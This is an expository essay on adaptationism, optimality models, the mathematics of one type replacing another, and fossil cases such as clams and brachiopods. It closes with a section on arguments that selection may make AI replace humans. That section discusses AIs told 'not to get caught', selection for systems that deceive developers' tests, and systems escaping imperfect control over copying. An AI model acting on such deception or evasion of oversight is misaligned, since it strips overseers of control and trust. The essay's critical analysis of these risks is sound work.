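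Even where selection is strong, it may not determine which solution evolves. Gould and Lewontin describe *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail that almost always has a white, thick, squat shell on windy, rocky coasts. It has at least two ways of becoming white, two of thickening the shell and three of becoming squat, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. They doubt it is useful to ask why one island's combination is better than another's.

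Gould and Lewontin's most damaging charge was that biologists accepted adaptive stories without testing them. David Barash had placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. At first the returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser extent, their own mates, but their aggression declined each time. Barash argued that it declined because a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males might simply have recognised the dummy. Showing it to other males for the first time after egg-laying would have separated the two explanations.

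When Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates after inspecting the dummy. Morton's team suggested that eastern males find it harder to replace a mate and so would lose too much by being aggressive. Both results were now consistent with natural selection, and Gould and Lewontin asked "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study".

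Checking an adaptive explanation can show that it is wrong. In an anecdote told by Francis Galton, the philosopher Herbert Spencer proposed that fingerprint ridges protect the openings of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that the glands open along the tops of the ridges.

The critique also distinguished a trait's current use from the reason it evolved. In 1982 Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term exaptation for a feature now used for something selection did not originally shape it to do. Feathers are the usual example, since dinosaurs that could not fly had them, probably for warmth or display. Exaptation makes traits harder to forecast as well as to explain. An optimality model of feathers as insulation could have predicted their thickness, but it would not have included flight among their benefits.

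### The replies

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defended the method against its critics in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983). He accepted that people could apply it badly, but argued that asking what an organ is for had been the basis of every advance in physiology. For example, William Harvey asked why veins have valves, which helped him discover how blood circulates. Mayr also thought biologists should try selective explanations first and turn to chance only when those had failed, because nobody can prove directly that a trait arose by chance.

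Mayr's advice is reasonable as an order for testing explanations, but it is risky as a rule for drawing conclusions. An imaginative biologist can always think of another selective explanation, so the point at which all such explanations have failed may never come.

Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990). They argued that a model tests whether the biologist has correctly identified the options, payoff and limits, not whether nature optimises in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* summarises their reply to the objection that genetics can block the best trait, which is that new mutations remove such obstacles over evolutionary time. It adds that this works only if the right mutations appear and the environment stays stable for long enough, and that nobody knows how often both happen.

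The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), arguing that the triangular spaces in San Marco were not forced on the builders, who could have joined the dome to the arches in other ways and may have chosen a shape that suited mosaics. He thought biologists can identify a by-product only by working out what design would have required, so the critics were using adaptationist reasoning too. He also claimed that such reasoning "is not optional".

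Dennett has a point about by-products, because calling a clam's pattern useless involves asking what use it could have. But in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) warns that people who call a scientific approach unavoidable have a very poor record. In 1790 Kant called it absurd to hope that anyone would explain a blade of grass by natural laws without design, and Darwin gave such an explanation less than seventy years later.

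### Three kinds of adaptationism

Some of this dispute arises because the two sides defend and attack different claims. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of adaptationism. Empirical adaptationism is the view that selection is so powerful, and the variation it acts on so plentiful, that selection alone is largely enough to predict and explain what evolves. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the apparent design of organisms is biology's most important question and that selection is the answer. Methodological adaptationism is the advice that researchers should look for good design first.

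None of these implies another. The biologist Richard Dawkins, for example, can accept that most change in DNA is neutral, with no effect on fitness, because he is interested in the changes that produce eyes and wings. Godfrey-Smith concludes that Gould and Lewontin's critique challenges empirical and methodological adaptationism but leaves explanatory adaptationism largely intact, since by-products and drift can be common without explaining how an eye came to work so well. Gould himself later said that the paper was not an attack on natural selection, only on the idea that it explains everything about the form of organisms.

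Forecasting depends on empirical adaptationism, because predicting a trait from selection alone works only if selection overrides ancestry, drift and development in that case. Methodological adaptationism requires less, because a trait that differs from the predicted optimum can still reveal an unsuspected constraint. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) similarly argues that optimality models will remain useful even if adaptationism is rejected.

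### Testing whether traits are optimal

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, proposed a way to test the empirical claim. They distinguish three statements about any trait, from weakest to strongest: selection played some role in its evolution, selection was an important cause, and selection is enough to explain it because the trait is locally optimal. A trait is locally optimal if it is the best of the alternatives that are realistic for that organism, so the lack of flying elephants does not count against selection.

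To support the strongest statement, a model that includes only selection must first predict the right numbers within statistical error. A trend in the right direction isn't enough, as Orzack and Sober show with the *Nasonia* sex-ratio data that John Werren published in 1980. One textbook described the fit with theory as incredibly precise, while another author saw a great deal of scatter.

Individuals must also fit the prediction. If the best share of sons is 25%, and half the mothers produce 10% sons and the other half 40%, the average is 25% even though no mother produces the best share.

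After reading hundreds of studies, Orzack and Sober found only two sets that met both requirements. One concerned digger wasps. A female either digs a nest or enters one dug by another female, and she makes about 12 such decisions in her lifetime. In a New Hampshire population, the mix of the two behaviours matched the model, and individuals did not differ significantly in their mix. The same model failed for a population of the same species in Michigan. The other set covered 12 strains of *Nasonia*, each descended from a single female. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but the ratios did not match the predicted values and the strains differed from one another. Selection was therefore important in *Nasonia*, but the trait was not optimal.

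Orzack and Sober thought that 40 or 50 studies of this quality might settle whether adaptationism is true as a general claim. They would accept it if 45 out of 50 traits proved optimal. *Optimality Explanations* notes that few if any biologists use optimality models to test this general claim.

In their 1996 reply, *Testing Adaptationism* (reprinted 2017), Brandon and Rausher called both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed". One of their objections, as Godfrey-Smith explains it, is that the test counts a trait in favour of adaptationism whenever a selection-only model fits the data, even if a drift-only model would fit equally well. Orzack and Sober did say that such ties require more evidence, but not in their main statement of the test. Godfrey-Smith proposes comparing selection models with drift or developmental models of similar complexity to see which predicts best. This would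 make the test fairer, and researchers could still check individuals as well as averages.

### What an equilibrium leaves out

Biologists have made their best predictions when they knew which options were available to the organism. A wasp mother controls fertilisation, so small changes in her behaviour can produce any share of sons from none to all. Vertebrate mothers have no such simple means of control, and *Beyond sex allocation* notes that biologists still disagree about whether vertebrates adjust their sex ratios at all.

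The payoff also has to stay roughly the same for long enough. In a species that mates where it hatches, sons compete with their brothers in every generation, but the best beak for a finch on Daphne Major changed with the rains. And the population must have, or soon acquire, heritable variation in the right direction. The *Nasonia* strains differed genetically, but Orzack and Sober suspect that the genetics of the trait kept them from reaching the optimum.

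Even when all these conditions hold, an equilibrium model describes only the states in which a population would stop changing. If there are several, the model can't predict which one the population will reach. In many snails, individuals whose shells coil in opposite directions have trouble mating, so the more common type has the advantage. A population is therefore stable if all its snails coil to the left or all coil to the right, and which state evolves depends on where the population started and on chance.

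The formula (n − 1)/2n also has no term for time. A population might reach the predicted ratio in fifty generations or in a million, depending on which mutations are available and sometimes on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman's distinction between short-term and long-term evolution. In the short term, selection sorts a fixed set of genotypes and may stop well short of the optimum. Over the long term, new mutations keep changing that set, so the population may eventually reach the optimum. The optimum is the same throughout, so we cannot tell from it alone how far along the population is.

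New options are even harder to predict, because the modeller has to list the options at the start. Hamilton's formula assumes an insect that can choose the sex of each egg, so it wouldn't help us predict the evolution of such an insect. The encyclopedia also reports a related point from Jon Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith, that what selection explains depends on scale. Selection may explain a population's position well among the few nearby peaks on the adaptive landscape. But most of the space of conceivable bodies is empty, and constraints often explain why.

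## When a fitter type replaces its rival

When two types already exist and selection favours A over B, we can predict that A will replace B only if we make four more assumptions. A must keep the same advantage throughout, the two types must compete for the same resources, offspring must inherit their parents' type, and A must not die out by chance while it is rare. If any of these fails, B may persist indefinitely, or A may disappear.

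### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that for every descendant a B leaves in the next generation, an A leaves e^s, which is about 1 + s when s is small. If A's frequency is f, the ratio of A to B is f/(1 − f). Statisticians call this ratio the odds, and here it grows by a factor of e^s each generation. Taking logarithms gives

ln[fₜ/(1 − fₜ)] = ln[f₀/(1 − f₀)] + st,

so the log-odds rise by s per generation. With an advantage of 1%, going from 0.1% to 99.9% means raising the odds from 1/999 to 999. The log-odds then increase by 2 × ln 999, or about 13.8, which takes about 1,380 generations. Bacteria in Lenski's experiment would need about seven months, and humans about 35,000 years.

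A's frequency rises slowly at first. It takes about 470 generations to reach 10%, another 440 to reach 90%, and 470 more to reach 99.9%.

### Dying out while rare

The formula treats A's growth as smooth, which is a poor approximation when there are only a few of them. Suppose the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + s (a Poisson distribution), and let p be the chance that one individual's line survives for good. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do, which gives

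1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p).

For small s, the solution is p ≈ 2s, so a single mutant with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of founding a lasting line.

In a population of a million, 0.1% is a thousand individuals, and the chance that all their lines die out is negligible. In a population of 10,000, 0.1% is ten individuals, and all ten lines will die out about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). In the smaller population, the forecast that A will take over in 1,380 generations would therefore be wrong about four times out of five, although the same mutation might arise again later and succeed.

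### Advantages that change

If A's advantage varies, the total change in log-odds is the sum of its advantages in each generation. Suppose A has an advantage of 1% in nine generations out of ten and a disadvantage of 10% in the tenth, perhaps because of a drought. Over ten generations the log-odds change by 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, so A slowly disappears even though selection usually favours it. If the bad generations come at random, a biologist who watches for five generations has a 59% chance of seeing none.

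New rivals can also erase an advantage. Suppose A is 1% fitter than B and has reached 10% when a mutation makes one B individual 3% fitter than the other Bs. That individual's descendants outgrow A and eventually displace it. A set of talk slides from KITP gives the simple rule in its continuous form, df/dt = sf(1 − f), and explains that forecasters must also consider which mutations occur together in the same genome.

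The advantage may also depend on how common A itself is. The usual illustration is the hawk–dove game, which grew out of 1973 work by John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals contest something that raises the winner's fitness by V. Two hawks fight until one is hurt, which lowers its fitness by C. Doves retreat from hawks, and when two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the prize. The table gives the average payoff to the animal in the left-hand column.

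| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff exceeds a dove's by (V − pC)/2. Let V be 0.02 and C be 0.08. When hawks are very rare, their advantage is 0.01, the same as A's above, so they spread almost exactly as A did. But their advantage shrinks as they meet each other more often, reaching zero at p = V/C, or 25%. Above that, doves do better. Someone who measured the hawks' advantage when they made up 0.1% of the population and applied the simple formula would forecast a population made up almost entirely of hawks.

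In this game, a type can also spread without making the population better off. The average payoff is 0.01 when all are doves and 0.0075 at the balance of 25% hawks. If injuries were less serious, with C at 0.015, hawks would replace doves completely and then average only 0.0025.

Sometimes a type benefits from being common. Some snails, for example, have trouble mating with partners whose shells coil the other way. In such cases, a rare type may never spread, even if it would do better once established.

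### Room for two

The standard model of competition between species comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on it independently in the 1920s. For two species with numbers N₁ and N₂,

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁[1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂[1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂].

K is the number of individuals of a species that the environment can support when the other species is absent, and r is the species' growth rate when it is rare. The term α₁₂ measures how much each member of species 2 holds back species 1, relative to another member of species 1. If α₁₂ is 0.6, the effect is 60% as large.

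Let K₁ be 1,000, K₂ be 800, α₁₂ be 0.6 and α₂₁ be 0.5. Species 1 looks stronger because it can reach higher numbers. But when species 2 is rare and species 1 is at 1,000, the crowding that species 2 experiences is equivalent to only 500 of its own members, well below the 800 it can sustain, so it increases. By the same reasoning, species 1 increases when it is rare. Setting both growth rates to zero gives

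N₁ = (1,000 − 0.6 × 800)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 743

N₂ = (800 − 0.5 × 1,000)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 429.

Both species persist. Changing only the α terms gives quite different results, as the table shows.

| α₁₂ | α₂₁ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Both persist, at about 743 and 429 |
| 1 | 1 | Species 1 replaces species 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Whichever species is established first keeps the other out |

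The higher K decides the outcome by itself only when the two species use the environment in exactly the same way, as in the second row. In the third row, each species harms the other more than it harms itself. Species 1 can't invade a population of 800 of its rivals, because they crowd it as much as 1,200 of its own members would. If a disaster reduced both species to ten individuals each and they had the same growth rate, species 1 would win.

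Competition can contribute to the extinction of the weaker species even where the model predicts that both will persist. Species 2 falls from 800 to 429, and a smaller population is more likely to die out in a bad year.

### One generation at a time

George Price also published a general equation for evolutionary change, in 1970. If z is the value of a trait in a parent, w is its number of offspring, and Δz is the average difference between those offspring and the parent, then the change in the population's average is

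Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)]/w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of offspring. The first term, the covariance, measures selection, because it is positive when individuals with higher values of z have more offspring. The second measures how far offspring differ from their parents.

To apply this to types, let z be 1 for A and 0 for B. Suppose each makes up half the population, A averages 1.01 offspring and B averages 1. The covariance is f(1 − f) × 0.01, or 0.0025. If every offspring inherits its parent's type, A's share of the population rises by about a quarter of a percentage point. But if 2% of A's offspring are B, the second term is 0.5 × 1.01 × (−0.02), or about −0.010, and A's share falls by about three-quarters of a percentage point, even though A has more offspring than B. If only 0.2% of A's offspring are B, A increases when rare but stops increasing at about 80% of the population.

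The Price equation holds for any population because it only accounts for changes that have happened. It takes each parent's number of offspring as given and does not explain why some parents have more than others. In the hawk–dove example, the covariance is +0.00054 when 10% are hawks, zero at 25%, and −0.0025 at 50%. The equation describes each of these generations correctly, but we also need the payoff table to calculate how the covariance changes with the proportion of hawks. A positive covariance therefore shows that selection favours A in one generation, but whether A will replace B depends on all the generations that follow.

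### Coexistence in a flask

Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* seems close to the simple case. The food and temperature stay the same, the populations are large, and cells copy their genes almost perfectly. Researchers therefore did not expect lasting coexistence. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* reports that they found it by accident, when they noticed that one population formed colonies of two sizes. They called the types L and S, for large and small. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that both types kept evolving and coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, and that no third type arose that could replace them both.

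The two types divide up the food. L grows faster on glucose, the main food researchers supplied, while S does better on acetate, a waste product the cells release as they use glucose.

Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced samples from all twelve populations at 500-generation intervals. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, which analyses data from the same experiment, describes prominent competition in nine of the twelve populations between lineages carrying different beneficial mutations. In some populations, separate lineages coexisted for over 10,000 generations while new mutations took over within each lineage. A lineage with a constant advantage would need one below 0.044% per generation for both lineages to stay between 10% and 90% for that long (a log-odds change of 4.4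 divided by 10,000). More likely, each lineage does better when it is rare, as researchers have demonstrated for L and S.

It isn't clear how common such coexistence is. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions whether it is a general feature of long-term evolution. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* found none in several kinds of microbe over about 3,000 generations, but notes that new coexisting lineages took about 16,000 generations on average to appear in Lenski's experiment. Even the 10,000 generations of the yeast experiment may therefore have been too few.

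Whether one type replaces another also depends on the strains already living in the environment. In *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut*, when *E. coli* colonised mice that had no resident *E. coli* strain, it split into distinct types that coexisted for over 6,000 generations. In mice with a resident strain, successive mutants swept through the newcomers, which also acquired genes from other bacteria. Perhaps the resident strain already occupied the place that a second type would have taken.

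### Clams and brachiopods

Palaeontologists have long looked for replacement on a much larger scale. Brachiopods are shelled sea animals that look like clams but belong to a different phylum. They were very diverse for more than 200 million years, but clams are far more diverse today. The usual explanation was that clams were better designed and gradually displaced them.

A type that has one generation a year and takes 250 million years to go from 0.1% to 99.9% of a population has an average advantage over its rival of about 0.00000006 per generation. In any population much smaller than 18 million, drift would have a much larger effect than selection that weak. A slow replacement of one large group by another must therefore involve something else, such as differences in how fast each group gains and loses species. The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski modelled this kind of replacement with equations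 much like Lotka and Volterra's, applied to numbers of genera. In his model, an increase in clam genera slows the growth in brachiopod genera.

Stephen Jay Gould and Bradford Calloway counted the genera and found that clams had not gradually replaced brachiopods. In *Clams and brachiopods* (1980), they argued that a single event, the mass extinction at the end of the Permian about 252 million years ago, changed the balance because it devastated brachiopods and affected clams relatively little. Within each of the periods before and after the extinction, the numbers of clam and brachiopod genera tended to rise and fall together, whereas competition should make one fall as the other rises. They allowed that some of this match might only reflect how much rock of each age survives.

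Lee Hsiang Liow, Trond Reitan and Paul Harnik reopened the question in 2015, using a method for testing whether changes in one time series help predict later changes in another. They found that a rise in clam extinctions tended to precede the appearance of new brachiopod genera, as we would expect if clams had been holding brachiopods back.

Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, think mass extinctions explain this link better. The same method also implied that brachiopod extinctions led to new brachiopod genera, so both patterns could reflect recovery after a mass extinction. In their own analysis, when clams were diverse, brachiopods formed new genera more slowly, but so did clams, and the pattern disappeared in periods without a mass extinction. They also found that the brachiopod orders that survived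 the Permian extinction recovered their earlier diversity by the middle to late Jurassic, while living alongside clams.

This criticism seems right, but it does not mean the two groups were equally good at everything. At the end of the Permian, brachiopods went extinct at almost twice the rate of clams, and brachiopods began to recover about two million years later, when very hot seas had started to cool. Clams may have gained mainly because they tolerated heat better, which requires no competition. In modern cage experiments, mussels can kill brachiopods by crowding them, especially without predators, yet brachiopods are still much more abundant than clams in some places.

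Guo and colleagues leave open why clams diversified so quickly after the Jurassic and brachiopods did not. Harper and Peck (2024), in *The demise of large tropical brachiopods and the Mesozoic marine revolution*, suggest that predators played a part. Large brachiopods lived in shallow water from the poles to the tropics throughout the Jurassic, but large species in both major orders later disappeared from the tropics. Harper and Peck think an increase in shell-crushing predators best explains this pattern. Predation by a third species can therefore cause a group to lose ground to a rival.

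### Incumbents

A better competitor may also have to wait for an extinction. In the model with both α terms at 1.5, species 1 can't displace an established species 2, but it wins if a disaster clears the habitat first. Palaeontologists call this incumbent replacement. H. M. Steele-Petrović proposed in 1979 that clams had replaced brachiopods in this way, by moving into habitats that extinctions had emptied and then keeping brachiopods out. The surviving brachiopods recovered, which counts against her claim that clams kept them out.

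Mammals fit the pattern better, since large ones spread on land only after the dinosaurs died out. This suggests that dinosaurs had kept mammals from doing so earlier, but not that mammals were the better competitors. The fossils would look much the same if mammals were no better and just happened to survive.

### Winning fights without replacing the loser

Researchers can't observe whether the members of most fossil groups competed, but they can for bryozoans, small colonial animals that grow as crusts on rocks and shells. When two colonies meet, one often grows over the other. One group of bryozoans, the cheilostomes, usually overgrows an older group, the cyclostomes.

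Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021), in *When fossil clades 'compete'*, compiled 40,190 records of fossil cheilostome and cyclostome species from the past 150 million years. Cheilostomes overtook cyclostomes in the average local collection of fossils roughly 85 to 75 million years ago, and in the worldwide number of genera roughly 77 to 69 million years ago. Yet the number of cyclostome genera did not decline steadily afterwards, and cyclostomes survive today. Changes in each group's local share did not help predict how fast either group gained or lost genera worldwide.

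However, the analysis gave moderate support to a two-way link between cheilostome and cyclostome extinction rates, so that high extinction in one group tended to go with high extinction in the other. The team found little sign that cheilostome success harmed cyclostomes, the effect that simple displacement predicts.

Cyclostomes may persist because they reproduce or settle in ways that avoid such encounters. The team also had too few records of the contests themselves and used each group's share of species instead, so it could have missed a weak effect. Still, cheilostomes have been winning these contests for tens of millions of years without eliminating their rivals. *Interspecific interactions through 2 million years* similarly warns that the evolutionary consequences of an interaction are hard to infer from short-term observations.

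### Dogs and cats in North America

The best evidence for competitive replacement among these cases comes from the dog family, which has a rich fossil record in North America. Only one of its three subfamilies survives, the Caninae, which includes wolves, foxes and domestic dogs. In *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids*, Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues (2015) concluded that competition from other carnivores with similar ways of life contributed more to the loss of the other two than climate change or the evolution of body size did. These rivals raised the extinction rate of the two lost subfamilies and slowed the formation of new species, so new species did not replace those that died out.

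*Competition from the ancestors of cats drove the extinction of many species* (2015), a press release from the University of Gothenburg, reports that cats strongly reduced the survival of ancient dogs, but dogs had no such effect on cats. It suggests that cats were the more efficient predators.

The evidence for competition is still indirect, because the researchers inferred it from changes in the number of species. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* points out that overlapping patterns of diversity do not show competition without evidence that the animals used similar resources. It describes one suggestive period in North America, beginning about 16 million years ago, when the cat-like nimravids had died out and the bear-dogs were declining. This left dogs as the only candidates for the role of large, almost purely meat-eating predator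 until cats arrived about 10 million years ago.

Even here, the fitter predators did not replace the whole dog family. Tiago Quental, one of the study's researchers, told Agency FAPESP that competition from cats had apparently not affected the Caninae. The researchers assume that this subfamily survived because it lived differently from cats and from the dogs that died out. Its species still went extinct regularly, but new ones replaced them.

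## Claims that natural selection will make AI replace humans

Some writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will be fitter than humans, and that people will lose control of the world to it or die out. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving so much faster than living things that they would one day rule over people.

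Recent versions of the argument reach different conclusions: that AI must replace humans, that it will unless people prevent it, or only that it could under certain conditions. They also differ in how much they rely on natural selection.

### Succession by design

The computer scientist Richard Sutton makes the strongest claim. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued in four steps:

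1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. No step in his argument involves inheritance or reproduction, although the conclusion sounds like survival of the fittest. In his account, plants and animals are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He thinks AI begins an age of design, in which AIs will design other AIs and may not replicate at all. Evidence about natural selection therefore neither supports nor weakens his argument.

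The conclusion is inevitable only if every step is certain. If each of the four steps had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because countries can sometimes act together on one problem while disagreeing about most others. They eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, during the Cold War and without a world government. AI is a harder case, because a country that gives it up also gives up money and military power. The fourth step fits the way humans dominate other animals, but among people the most intelligent do not reliably end up in charge. If augmented humans take over, humans will have changed without AI replacing them. Sutton encourages people to welcome the change, but a forecast that AI will replace humans does not show that this would be good.

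### Competition between companies and countries

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety does rely on natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection acts on anything that meets Lewontin's three conditions (variation, inheritance and differences in fitness), whether or not it has genes.
2. AI systems will meet all three conditions. There will be many different ones, developers will base new ones on old ones, and people will copy the successful ones.
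3. Competition between companies and between countries will push people to hand decisions to AI and loosen safeguards, so natural selection may come to dominate AI development.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which spreads an individual's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this.
5. AIs will eventually outperform humans at almost everything.

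He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish and that humanity could lose control of its future. He also proposes countermeasures, such as designing AIs' motivations carefully and building institutions that reward cooperation, so he is claiming that this will probably happen unless people prevent it. A follow-up, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), hedges less, calling it an "unfortunate truth" that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans".

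The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. AIs that break the law could therefore spread even if hardly anyone wanted them to.

The first two premises are easy to accept but show little by themselves. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's own examples, also satisfy them. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft now builds its own browser on Chromium, but none of this threatened the people who used them. Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, but it only accounts for past changes and cannot predict which AIs will leave the most copies.

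He supports the fourth premise by noting that a population of altruists is unstable because selfish individuals can exploit it. That doesn't mean the selfish ones take over. In the hawk–dove example, a population of doves was also unstable, but it settled at 25% hawks. He also defines selfishness broadly. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job will often count, so many selfish AIs could spread without causing a catastrophe.

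The fifth premise compares abilities, while selection depends on how many copies each type leaves. Hendrycks points out that computer chips work at least a million times as fast as neurons, so an AI could do 11 days' worth of human thinking in one second. But a more able type does not always leave more copies. Farm chickens vastly outnumber tigers because people breed them, and an AI's fitness likewise depends on who decides whether to copy it.

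### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published a more conditional argument in the journal *PNAS*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, discuss systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Their argument, which HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also summarises, has five main premises:

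1. Developers already use evolutionary methods, and AI systems capable of full Darwinian evolution may soon follow.
2. Under breeders, evolution follows human criteria. But one of those criteria is greater cognitive ability, which may make the systems harder to control.
3. In an ecosystem, selection favours whatever copies itself best, which reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception.
4. AI systems and humans need some of the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later take resources that people need to survive.
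5. Any control over copying that is less than perfect will select for systems that can escape it.

Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI may replace or at least dominate humans if people fail to act. Steels calls it inevitable that AI development will make use of evolution, but not that AI will replace humans.

The evidence for the third premise includes experiments with software. In a program called Tierra, small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* reports that the results included parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception. None of this took much intelligence. Müller and colleagues think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human abilities, because even the rabies virus, which has no brain, manipulates the mammals it infects. Tierra shows what can happen once programs copy themselves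 freely, but its designer gave them that ability at the start, so the experiment is little evidence of how AI systems would come to have it.

### Who does the selecting

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely in reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but think it is only weakly Darwinian. They draw on Godfrey-Smith's view that being Darwinian is a matter of degree. Bacteria evolving through random mutations are clearly Darwinian, and a process is less so the more that foresight and planning determine which variants arise and survive.

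On this view, AI resembles a domesticated species. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction humans control. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to copy, and customers and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs if people choose them for docility. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger humanity if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

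Müller and colleagues reply that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. They argue that farmers selected for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect whether farmers can control the animals, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, and human control depends on humans being more intelligent. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

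Chess programs are a weak test because all they can do is choose chess moves. The claim about farm animals isn't quite right either, since breeders also selected against aggression, which affects control. They could do this because a dog's aggression is easy to see. More capable AI systems, however, may also be better at hiding behaviour their developers don't want.

The two sides also disagree about how much control today's developers have. Müller and colleagues think some methods are becoming more like an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). It repeatedly picks one, uses a language model to rewrite it, and tests the new version. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, mainly coding problems, so people still determine which agents have descendants.

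Many AI models are also available for anyone to download and modify, so no single breeder is in charge. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Müller and colleagues compare this to ecology. Boudry sees it as just domestication with many breeders, like the production of medieval crops by thousands of farmers. A criminal's AI may do great harm, but it does so because a human wanted it to. Boudry also thinks that AIs are less likely to all evolve in the same direction if their breeders have different aims.

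If Boudry is right, the way to forecast AI is to study what people want from it, and biology adds little. But breeders can also produce traits that nobody wants. Farmers who weed rice by hand pull up the plants that look least like rice. In some fields this has produced a barnyard grass whose seedlings closely resemble rice. The farmers fully controlled the rice but only partly controlled the weed. Similarly, an AI system could benefit from looking like what its developers want, even though they chose every test it had to pass.

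### Testing from the outside

Whether selection favours deceptive AI depends partly on how often developers catch the deception. Hendrycks thinks competition has been eroding safety for decades. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas today's systems learn from data in ways their makers do not fully understand. Boudry points out that companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, and cites evidence that newer models score better on tests of whether they behave as intended. Both views can be right, because models can behave better in tests while becoming harder to inspect.

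These opposing pressures mean that selection may favor deception in some generations and oppose it in others. Suppose deceptive systems have a 1% advantage in each generation in which developers don't catch them, and the log-odds of their share of the population fall by 0.2 in each generation in which developers do. They will spread only if developers catch them in fewer than about one generation in twenty.

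Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, think that developers will miss rare but catastrophic failures because they can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, a hundred thousand tests would miss the problem about 90% of the time, yet a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes the point but notes that breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is limited reassurance, because a dog's worst failure would do much less damage than an AI system's.

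His argument about today's deceptive behaviour is stronger. Language models learn from human writing, so they will produce lies in situations where a person would lie. A moth with mimicking wings has descendants because the deception works, but whether a model is copied does not usually depend on whether it fools a particular user. Its lies are therefore not evidence that selection has favoured lying. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whatever its origin, gives an AI leverage over people and could help it gain the ability to copy itself. This is a reason to worry about deception, but it doesn't show that evolution caused it.

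### The demand for a model

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who predicted an AI catastrophe had not produced a formal model of how it would happen. The objection applies to Hendrycks too. He states his premises in words, so nobody can calculate from them how strong competition must be before selection overrides human choices.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, provide a formal model of part of the problem. Each individual in their model takes action a with probability f and action b otherwise. In each generation, everyone who took the right action leaves m offspring and everyone else leaves none. Action a is right with probability p. A large lineage then grows at an average logarithmic rate of

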